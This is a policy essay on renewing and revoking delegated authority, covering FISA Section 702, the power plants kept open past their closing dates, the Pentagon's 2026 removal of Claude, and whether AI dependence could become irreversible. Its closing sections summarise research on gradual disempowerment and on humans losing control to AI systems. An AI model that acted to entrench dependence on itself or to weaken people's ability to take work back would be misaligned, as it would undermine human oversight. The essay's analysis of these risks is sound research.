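The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, which looks like the best evidence that renewal works. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that searches then rose by about a third, to 7,413 in 2025, which ODNI's annual report described as a slight increase.

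Most of the fall came too early for the 2024 law to have caused it. ODNI had already counted 57,094 searches for 2023. At that rate, the FBI would have made about 17,000 between January 1 and April 20, 2024, when the law took effect. It made 5,518 in all of 2024, so agents must have been searching at less than a third of the 2023 rate before any of the new rules applied.

The most likely cause is a set of changes the FBI began making in 2021, after reviewers found repeated violations. Its systems had previously included Section 702 data in searches by default, but after the change, agents had to opt in. The FBI later added approval requirements, and the 2024 law turned these into statute. That makes them harder for a future FBI director to drop, which is a benefit even if the law did little to reduce the number of searches.

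The prospect of renewal may still have caused some of the earlier fall, because an agency that has to ask for its powers again has a reason to fix an embarrassing problem first. In 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, described the new rules in a letter to senators who would soon vote on the program. But the changes began more than two years before the deadline, and the surveillance court was also pressing for them. Separating these causes would require a comparison, such as with a similar FBI database whose legal basis never expires.

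The count may also miss searches made with the filtering tools that worried a surveillance court judge in March 2026. If agents can find an American's messages with a filter that the FBI doesn't count as a search, the true drop is smaller than the published one.

### Rules for the next renewal bill

The simplest protection is to make a clean renewal the default. The bill that reaches the floor would change only the expiry date, and any other change would need its own majority. A member could then vote to renew the authority without having to accept a new power.

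A clean renewal preserves whatever the last renewal added, so it isn't neutral. The clean renewal the White House wanted in 2026 would have kept the wider definition of companies from 2024. A rule requiring clean renewals is fair only if critics are also guaranteed votes on the limits they propose. Otherwise, the side that likes the existing terms can win by preventing votes on any changes.

Each new power should then get a separate vote, early enough for members to learn what it would do. The timing matters because the House voted separately on the new definition in 2024 and still approved it. A hearing at which landlords and data-center owners asked whether the definition covered them might have changed the result, or at least the wording. Separate votes can break up a useful bargain in which one side accepts a new power in return for a new limit. Where two changes depend on each other,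 members could vote on them as a pair.

The last rule is a minimum time to read the bill. The House normally gives members 72 hours, but a majority can waive that requirement. Kysar sees this weakness in limits that Congress enforces on itself. Seventy-two hours is also too short to assess a clause like the 2024 definition, whose effects depended on how companies' equipment was set up.

A legislature could require any new power to be in the renewal bill earlier, such as 30 days before the expiry date. Any power added after that would expire in six months unless members approved it in a separate vote. Leaders could still vote to override the rule, but they would have to explain why the power could not wait. Supporters of an urgent power could introduce it that week in a separate bill.

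## Building the replacement before the term ends: power plants the grid needs

A legislature cannot refuse renewal when nobody else can do the work, and separate votes on new powers do little to help. Electricity regulators face the same problem when an owner wants to close a power plant that the local grid still needs. They usually use a reliability-must-run contract, which pays the owner to keep the plant available while other companies build its replacement.

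### Why an owner may be unable to close a plant

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand at every moment, and each power line can carry only so much. A plant near a city supplies power that lines from elsewhere may not have the capacity to bring in, and it helps keep the voltage steady. If it closes too early, the grid operator may have to cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout.

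Owners often want to close a plant because it costs more to run than it earns. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., lets an owner decline a reliability-must-run contract. Declining is hard, though, because customers and officials would blame the owner for any blackout and the federal government can order a plant to run in an emergency. Talen Energy (2023), which owns the Brandon Shores and H.A. Wagner plants near Baltimore, wrote that it did not want such a contract but was willing to accept one for Brandon Shores.

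Unlike most delegates facing a renewal, Talen wanted to leave. It could still bargain hard over the terms because Baltimore depended on its plants.

### From closure notice to closure

In PJM's region, the process has five steps:

1. The owner tells PJM when it intends to close the plant.
2. PJM studies how the grid would perform without it. If the study finds no reliability problem, the plant can close on the owner's date.
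3. If there is a problem, PJM decides which new lines or equipment would solve it, estimates when they will be ready and asks the owner to stay until then.
4. An owner that agrees can ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve a yearly payment based on the cost of keeping the plant available. Local customers pay it, minus some of what the plant earns in PJM's markets.
5. Once the new equipment is working, the plant can close.

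The end date in the contract is therefore an estimate of when the replacement will be ready. The city needs reliable power, but it needs the plant to provide it only until the new lines can replace it.

### Brandon Shores and its late replacement

Talen planned to close both plants on May 31, 2025. PJM found that the closures would endanger the grid and at first expected the necessary transmission lines to be finished by the end of 2028. In January 2025, Talen, PJM, Maryland's utility regulator and several customer groups agreed on a contract to keep the plants running until May 31, 2029. It pays $145 million a year for Brandon Shores and $35 million a year for Wagner, according to Talen Energy. FERC approved the contract that spring (Talen Energy, *FERC Approves Reliability Must Run Settlement Agreement for Units*, 2025).

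Talen had asked for $215.8 million a year, while FERC's trial staff, who examine the evidence in such cases, calculated a fair cost of $97.3 million. The settlement set the price at $180 million, about 70 percent of the way from the staff's figure to Talen's. FERC accepted it because the settlement had other benefits. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), a state office that represents utility customers, has appealed. The price looks like a result of the hold-up problem described earlier, since Baltimore had no quick alternative.

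The replacement has also become slower and more expensive. PJM's plan included a $796 million project to address the closure of Brandon Shores, according to RTO Insider's *ER23-2612*. *Maryland's last coal plant likely to get another extension* (Condon, 2026) reports that one line, which PJM assigned to Baltimore Gas & Electric without competitive bidding because it was urgent, has since doubled in cost to about $1.5 billion. The companies building the lines expect trouble with land, permits and supplies, and some projects are now several years late. In June 2026 Talen and PJM asked FERC to extend the contract to May 2031, six years after the plants were due to close.

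PJM has also expanded the list of projects that must be finished first, so the contract now depends on some that were not in the original replacement plan. One is the Maryland Piedmont line, which would cross 67 miles of mostly rural land and may not be ready until late 2028, according to WCBM's *PSEG plans to push back Maryland Piedmont power line completion until 2028*. PJM cites "unprecedented" growth in demand and requests to close other plants. David Lapp, who heads the People's Counsel office, told Condon that the growth comes from data centers, almost all of them outside Maryland.

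Maryland customers pay for the contract and for any repairs the plants need. The fixed payments would total $1.08 billion over six years. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it had left these two plants out. Lapp's office argued that the omission raised consumers' costs by $5 billion. The plants now count in the auctions, and customers get the revenue as a credit that could offset some or all of the fixed payments, although the same customers pay the auction prices that fund it.

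### Who gains from delay

Talen could profit more from the extension than from the original contract. The trial staff's $97.3 million included enough to pay off the plants' remaining book value by May 2029. After that, the People's Counsel argues, customers should owe little more than fixed operating and maintenance costs, which a staff witness put at $67 million a year. Talen proposes to keep charging about $180 million a year. On these figures, the amount it charges above costs would rise from about $83 million a year to $113 million.

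Generous contracts can also encourage more owners to announce closures, if they can earn more that way than by competing. Plants under these contracts also do not face the performance obligations that PJM places on plants in its capacity market.

Companies that build transmission lines generally earn a regulated return on what they spend, so a more expensive line can be worth more to them. Lorig Charkoudian, a Democratic state legislator, told Condon that PJM's poor planning had benefited both generation and transmission companies. That does not mean anyone delayed the lines on purpose. Talen does not build them, and a transmission company usually waits longer for its full return if a line is late.

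Earlier planning might have avoided some of the cost. In 2024 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, published a study that proposed batteries and upgrades to existing lines as an alternative to keeping Brandon Shores open. PJM called the idea "technically non-viable as a standalone solution". A state bill to have batteries at the site independently evaluated passed one chamber that year but stalled in the other. The Sierra Club also wants PJM to look for places that are one closure away from a shortage before any owner gives notice. Talen gave about two years' notice in 2023, but the replacement is now likely to take about eight years.

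### Campbell and the 90-day orders

The federal government has used a different method at J.H. Campbell, a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in Michigan. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant on May 31, 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, approved the plan, and Consumers bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant to help replace it. Eight days before the closing date, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered that the plant stay available.

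Wright used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 law that lets the government direct the electricity system in an emergency. Orders that may conflict with environmental rules last up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew them as long as he considers them necessary. When the Energy Department wrote its rules for this power in 1981, it said a utility "must solve long-term problems itself", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026).

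By November 2026 Wright had issued seven orders for Campbell, the last running to February 12, 2027. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) also lists renewals for six other plants in Pennsylvania, Indiana, Washington, Colorado and Florida that were due to retire.

The government argues that the Midwest is running short of power plants while demand from data centers and factories grows. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), the sixth for Campbell, cites a finding by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, that the MISO region faces a high risk of shortfalls over the next five years. The order also notes that MISO declared an energy emergency during a winter storm in January 2026. The department further argues that a coal plant is hard to restart once its workers, contracts and permits are gone. This is a serious point, because one lapse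 could make the closure permanent even if a shortage appeared a month later.

The evidence that the region needs more capacity is stronger than the evidence that it needed Campbell. MISO had not identified a reliability risk from closing the plant and apparently did not ask for the order. The economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee joined a court brief that called the first order unnecessary (Olson, Sercy and Norris (2026), in *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention*). According to the sixth order, Campbell generated about 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026, roughly 28 percent of what it could have produced at full power. But a plant can run because its power is cheaper than the next option, so that output does not show that the region would have had blackouts without it. A year without blackouts also does not show that the plant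 had no value as insurance.

Estimates of the cost differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Cook (2026), in *DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M*, put the plant's losses at more than $135 million by February.
- In May a lawyer for Consumers told an appeals court that the net cost so far was $43 million, according to Inside Climate News. Opponents of the orders gave much higher estimates.
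- By November the company had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.
- Environmental groups estimate more than $600,000 a day, as Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, reports. That comes to about $320 million from the planned closing date to mid-November.

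The $43 million figure is presumably net of what the plant earned from selling power, so high winter prices may explain why it is lower than February's figure. The environmental groups' estimate is close to the company's total spending, which suggests it leaves out much of the income from power sales. Consumers Energy is recovering its extra costs from Midwestern customers. Closing Campbell had been part of a plan to save customers $600 million through 2040.

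The sixth order also bars Campbell from counting as a capacity resource, so utilities cannot use it to meet their capacity requirements. Customers therefore pay for both the plant and the capacity that utilities must secure elsewhere. Maryland's People's Counsel objected to a similar double payment at Brandon Shores.

Consumers Energy wanted to close the plant, so it does not obviously benefit from delay. Coal suppliers benefit more clearly, and Daly describes the orders as part of a wider effort by President Trump to support the coal industry.

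### What the courts decided

On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority, the first ruling against these orders (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm that needs immediate action by the department specifically. They said the "mere possibility" of a shortage was not enough and that planning for an adequate supply was mainly the states' job. They also warned that such a broad definition of an emergency would encourage the federal government to step in often and would "threaten the stability of the energy market" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

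The ruling canceled the first Campbell order, which had expired more than a year earlier. The challengers filed their case in July 2025, and the department issued five more orders before the court decided it. Each order ended long before a court could rule on it, which weakened the control that short terms are supposed to provide.

The department asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to state decisions (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, saying that the ruling limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Wright issued the seventh order while the request was pending. The court has since rejected the request, Howland (2026) reported on December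 8 in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*. The dispute could still go to the Supreme Court.

Section 202(c) can also work much like a reliability-must-run contract. Starting in June 2017, the department repeatedly renewed orders that let two coal units in Virginia run when the grid needed them, despite limits on their mercury emissions, while a transmission facility was being built. The orders ended in March 2019. At Campbell, the department has named no project whose completion would end the orders. It expects a faster process for approving new plants to add little capacity for several years, so by its own reasoning the shortage will outlast many more 90-day terms.

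Repeated short orders also make a plant harder to maintain. The Congressional Research Service questions whether owners will make long-term investments in plants that run mainly under emergency orders. Talen made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that it could not responsibly run its Maryland plants under "rolling temporary conditions".

### Diablo Canyon's reversed closure

California was late to order a replacement for Diablo Canyon, its last nuclear plant. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), agreed in 2016 to close the plant when its federal licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. State regulators approved the closure in 2018. In 2021, after a heat wave had led to rolling blackouts in August 2020, they ordered electricity suppliers to obtain 11,500 megawatts of new capacity, including 2,500 megawatts of zero-emission power to replace Diablo Canyon.

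In September 2022, about two years before the first closing date, the legislature changed course and allowed the plant's two reactors, which supply almost a tenth of the state's electricity, to run until 2029 and 2030. It also authorized a loan to PG&E of up to $1.4 billion. Customers across much of the state pay for the extra years. Instead of the usual return on investment, PG&E receives about $100 million a year in fixed payments plus a fee for each megawatt-hour.

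The law lets state regulators set earlier closing dates for Diablo Canyon if suppliers have already built and connected enough new clean power. It is hard to decide how much is enough, because the more than 15,000 megawatts of batteries California has added can cover an evening peak but do not generate electricity, while Diablo Canyon runs day and night. PG&E has applied for federal licenses lasting another 20 years, so supporters could ask the legislature for a further extension.

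### Tying the end to a finished replacement

| Case | What has to be finished | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia coal units | One transmission facility | Ended March 2019 |
| Brandon Shores and Wagner | A list of grid projects, which has grown | May 2031, if FERC approves |
| Diablo Canyon | Enough new clean power for regulators to allow an earlier closure | 2029 and 2030 |
| Campbell | No named project | February 2027, renewable |

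A mandate to run an old plant until its replacement is finished gives someone a project to build, which an expiry date alone does not. Customers then pay for the project that will let them stop paying for the old plant, whereas the money spent under the emergency orders at Campbell only keeps the plant open longer. But whoever builds the replacement, or decides when it is good enough, also gains power over how long the mandate lasts.

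The list of required work should therefore be fixed at the start. If new demand later requires more work, it should be decided separately whether the old delegate must stay and who pays. In Maryland, this rule would have forced PJM to justify each added project and could have shifted some of the cost to the data centers that Lapp blames.

Once the original term ends, payments should also fall to the cost of keeping the plant open. Paying $67 million a year instead of $180 million would cut the cost of the two-year extension in Maryland by about $226 million, before repairs and credits, and Talen would gain little from the delay. The payment could not go much below the cost of staying open, because the owner might then refuse to keep the plant running.

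Penalties for late construction are harder to design because a company can hire more workers but cannot issue its own permits. A large penalty might also lead it to demand a higher price or a later deadline. A fixed review date is still useful, because otherwise a project that never finishes would extend the old mandate indefinitely.

Campbell's owner had bought replacement capacity and had its regulators' approval before the closing date, but the federal government decided that the region needed both plants. A completion condition should therefore also specify who may reopen the decision once the replacement is ready, and what evidence they must produce.

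## Withdrawing an AI system already in use: the Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department decided to stop using Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. Unlike the owner of the Campbell coal plant, it had no full replacement ready. It gave its staff and contractors about six months to stop using Claude and moved to other models as they became ready. The department broke off the arrangement partway through, so no mandate was expiring, but the case still tests whether a public body can drop an AI supplier that its staff rely on.

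### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that attack without human involvement. The company said Claude could not yet be used safely for either purpose, according to a March court order posted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred the two uses Anthropic restricted (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026)). The department also argued that both categories had many gray areas and that it could not argue individual cases with a private company (Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company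 "supply chain risk"* (2026)). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, "and not operational decision-making".

Anthropic refused the new term on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

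The department made two designations, each under a different law. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026)). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals court applied a broader procurement law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law covers a supplier able to change how its product works, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have required deliberate subversion. The second designation therefore stands. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive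 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### How far Claude had spread

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude reached those networks through Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a defense software company (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Anthropic announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the classified networks until the last week of February 2026, when the Pentagon cleared a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

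By then military staff were using Claude to search large datasets and summarize intelligence, and developers across the Pentagon were writing software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March, Claude also supported operations in the war with Iran and stayed in use after the blacklisting.

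But Claude did not run any of this by itself. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the department used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and could not trigger a weapon. The department had also depended on Claude for only about fifteen months, so many of the people using it would have remembered how they worked without it.

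### What had to be replaced

Replacing the model took less time than reworking the software built around it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", which the magazine says takes minutes. But Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to one of Reuters' sources, and developers stood to lose the agents they had made for sifting data.

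Any replacement also needed security certification. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that sells security software to the government, told Reuters that recertifying a system after such a change could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Users' habits were the least visible obstacle. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking, and the heaviest users had the most to relearn. Kahn worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

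How hard it was to withdraw Claude depended on choices made well before the dispute. Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, and Palantir faced the same order, but only Palantir had built a major product around Claude. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work relied on a single model supplier, though this was the company's own forecast.

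### Slow compliance in March

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump gives agencies already using Anthropic's products six months to phase them out |
| March 6 | The department's chief information officer orders removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days |
| September 2 | The 180 days end |
| September 10 | Michael says that about 90 percent of the move is complete |
| September 30 | Michael's target for the rest |
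| October | The department says that its use of Claude has ended |

Many staff did not want to stop using Claude. One contractor told Reuters that career IT people at the department "hate this move" because they had finally gotten operators comfortable with AI. A Pentagon technologist said some users were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building new workflows with Claude. Those users were becoming more dependent on Claude after the order to stop using it.

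Others were betting on a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would agree before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and leaving Claude in a way that would let them return quickly. Flood insurance agents similarly bet on each extension. The bet on Claude was reasonable, too. Later that month Judge Lin suspended the measures before her. But in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)), and the removal continued.

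The evidence of resistance comes from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, and nobody has said what share of offices were slow to comply. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". By July the Air Force Research Laboratory had told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, ahead of the department's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

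### From the first tests to the October statement

On March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

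In September Michael told reporters that the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that the department would finish the whole move by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If "months" means at least two, Maven was off Claude within about four and a half months of Trump's order.

That is much faster than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. He may have been describing a normal certification, and the department had reason to hurry this one. It could have done so by assigning more people to the reviews or by making them less thorough, and less thorough reviews would matter a good deal for a system that helps choose targets. Michael also did not explain what his 90 percent referred to. If he meant 90 percent of systems, the rest could require much more than a tenth of the work.

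In October the department said it had stopped using Claude, while sources told the BBC that some use had continued past the deadline. Both accounts can be true if that use ended before the department made its statement. By Michael's own figure, about a tenth of the classified work had not moved by September 10, eight days after the 180 days ran out.

The department had also told the courts that it needed to act urgently, and used this to justify acting before Anthropic could respond. Yet it kept using Claude for months, including in a war. Critics can fairly ask how dangerous the product was. The department could reasonably reply that removing Claude from live operations overnight might have been more dangerous than keeping it until a substitute was ready.

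### Why one supplier could go

The department removed its main supplier of classified AI in about seven months, roughly half the time Claude had been on those networks. It replaced the supplier, which was the delegate in the terms used for Syria, but kept using AI on classified networks.

Rival suppliers made the withdrawal possible. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had defense contracts and had agreed to "lawful" use. OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems within hours of the order against Anthropic. Anthropic had some hold-up power, but the department was willing to switch, however difficult that was, rather than accept terms it disliked.

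Anthropic's cooperation helped too. Amodei said the company's priority was to make sure troops would not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations", and discussed a "smooth transition" with the department. If Anthropic had cut off service in March, the Iran operations would have faced a gap of at least a month, by Stanley's estimate.

The department feared this. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". A customer that keeps an old version to avoid this influence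 falls behind as models improve.

The department did not show that it could do the work without AI. Some staff went back to Excel as a stopgap in March, and an official called the shift wasteful. By September the department was using models from several companies. Michael said its earlier reliance on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

Having several suppliers gives much less protection if they all object to the same thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of the order that he shared Anthropic's "red lines". OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then amended the deal to add limits on surveillance after criticism from the public and its own staff. If every supplier had refused, the department would have had to accept limits or go without. Henderson warned that the ruling makes such a refusal less likely, because Anthropic's replacement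 must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The department also removed Claude from all uses at once. It could have kept Claude for harmless work, such as summarizing documents, and barred it from operations where an interruption would be dangerous. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each use. Removing Claude everywhere made the decision simpler, but offices with no connection to the dispute lost a tool they liked.

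### What nobody has measured

It is unknown whether the military works better or worse without Claude. Michael said in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March a contractor had called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither offered test results. Michael had ordered the change and wanted it to look good, and the contractor was defending a tool he or she already used.

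Their comparisons were also made in different months. Michael was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude his users remembered. Models improved throughout 2026, so the replacements could easily be better than the version of Claude the department stopped using but worse than the version it would have had by then.

An unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, where users could not build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. Those restrictions could account for most of the twelvefold difference.

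The changeover may have caused greater losses than any lasting difference between the models. Analysts worked by hand for a time, developers rebuilt their agents, and users had to learn in wartime which mistakes the new system tended to make. Nobody has published an estimate of the hours or money this took, and errors in targeting or intelligence would probably stay secret. The department could have compared the two systems by giving them the same tasks while it still had both. It may have done so during the tests in June, but it has not published any results.

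## Whether AI mandates would become impossible to revoke sooner

The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, but its staff had relied on Claude for only about fifteen months, and rival models were available. A government would be in a worse position if an AI system had run a function for ten years and none of its employees still knew how to do the work.

An AI mandate would become impossible to revoke sooner than an ordinary program if the harm from letting it lapse grew faster, and there are good arguments that it would. But a government can replace one AI system with another much faster than it can build a new agency.

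### Why dependence might come faster

People have taken up AI faster than earlier technologies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which 39.4 percent of adults under 65 said they used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. That was nearly double the adoption rate of personal computers three years after they appeared. A technology that spreads this fast can become routine within a single five-year term. But adoption is a poor measure of dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month also counts as a user.

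Better evidence comes from a failed experiment by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI. It tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers by randomly barring them from using it on some of their tasks. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was barred. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. These programmers had a median of ten years' experience, so most could presumably still do the work without AI but preferred not to.

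Human skill declines next, and the decline may start before the AI system arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers have less reason to train anyone for it and students less reason to learn it. If so, the human skill a legislature would rely on if the mandate lapsed could already be weakening when the mandate begins.

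The pace of the work can also rule out a return to human staff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that once AI sets the pace, people need still more AI to keep up. If an AI system handles 10,000 permit applications a day and an official can handle 20, replacing the system would take 500 trained officials. Quick answers encourage more people to apply, so the office may have been much smaller before the mandate.

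Other systems then come to rely on the first one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm. The Pentagon changed its model quickly but was slow to rework the software built on it. The problem would be harder if that software belonged to courts, banks or hospitals, because the government could not rebuild it for them.

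The last reason is pressure from rivals. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a military without AI would be outmatched, so governments would feel forced to keep using AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to face the same pressure, because those that insist on close human oversight would lose business to those that don't. A legislature that ends its own mandate cannot make a rival country do the same. This pressure is strong for armies and trading firms but hardly affects a benefits office, which has no competitor.

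### From dependence to permanence

Both works also argue that the loss of control could become permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes this happening through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money. Eventually, shutting the systems down would take away people's livelihoods, and nobody would have the skills to do the systems' work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes, so a state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A sunset clause assumes that legislators who renew a bad mandate will answer to voters. Dependence on AI revenue would therefore make legislators less accountable for renewals, as well as making a lapse more harmful.

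These are arguments about incentives, and neither work measures how fast the process would be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not make a loss of control permanent. People may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanence has to explain how all of these would disappear.

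In Sahoo's simulations of a world with very advanced AI (*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, 2026), human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures follow from his assumptions, not from measurements. Even on the faster timetable, a legislature with a five-year sunset would vote on renewal about three times before that capacity was lost.

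### A model with a point of no return

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer the most explicit model of how people might lose the ability to take work back. It tracks H, human capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and D, the share of the work that people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the work they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. They learn slowly when they know little, but a small constant ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets them relearn from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own, at a rate set by γ. They also delegate more when others do, where D̄ is the average share delegated and δ is the strength of that social pressure.

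This creates a loop. Delegation erodes skill, so the AI's advantage grows and people delegate more. In simulations with 100 people, average human capability ends up as follows:

| AI capability (K) | Human capability in the long run (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The steepest fall comes at a K of about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. The threshold ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on their assumptions. They also compare AI systems with human experts on four professional tests and put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. If the model and that scale are both right, AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago, though they warn that such tests may overstate what AI can do in practice.

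Regular practice helps, but capability stays low unless people practice often. With K at 0.90, having people do a fifth of their work without AI leaves capability at 0.31 instead of 0.16, which is 92 percent higher but still low. Getting capability above one half takes two days in five without AI.

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their first equation allows a faster recovery. If a law ended all delegation (D = 0), capability would rise from zero to one half in about 4.6/α years. That is nine years if α is 0.5 a year, and about 350 years if α is 0.013, the value they fitted to national school mathematics scores. But children evidently learn mathematics much faster than that. Recovery is also faster if teachers and manuals survive. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the time by about two-thirds.

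They say the evidence supports the rates at which people lose skills, but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis, or the claim that the loss is irreversible. Even the evidence on rates is thin. They estimated each of four rates from a single observed decline, and one of those declines comes from a disputed study of Polish doctors. Their larger test, on school scores in 15 countries, measured the spread of the internet, not of AI.

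### What happens to skills after people use AI

Randomized trials show that people do worse immediately after losing AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, and the others solved 74 percent.

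That gap was probably too large, because weak participants in the AI group could use AI to pass a cutoff that removed weak participants from the other group. A second trial, with 585 people, tested everyone's skill beforehand and found a smaller gap. AI users went on to solve 71 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for people without AI. Most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 percent. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI.

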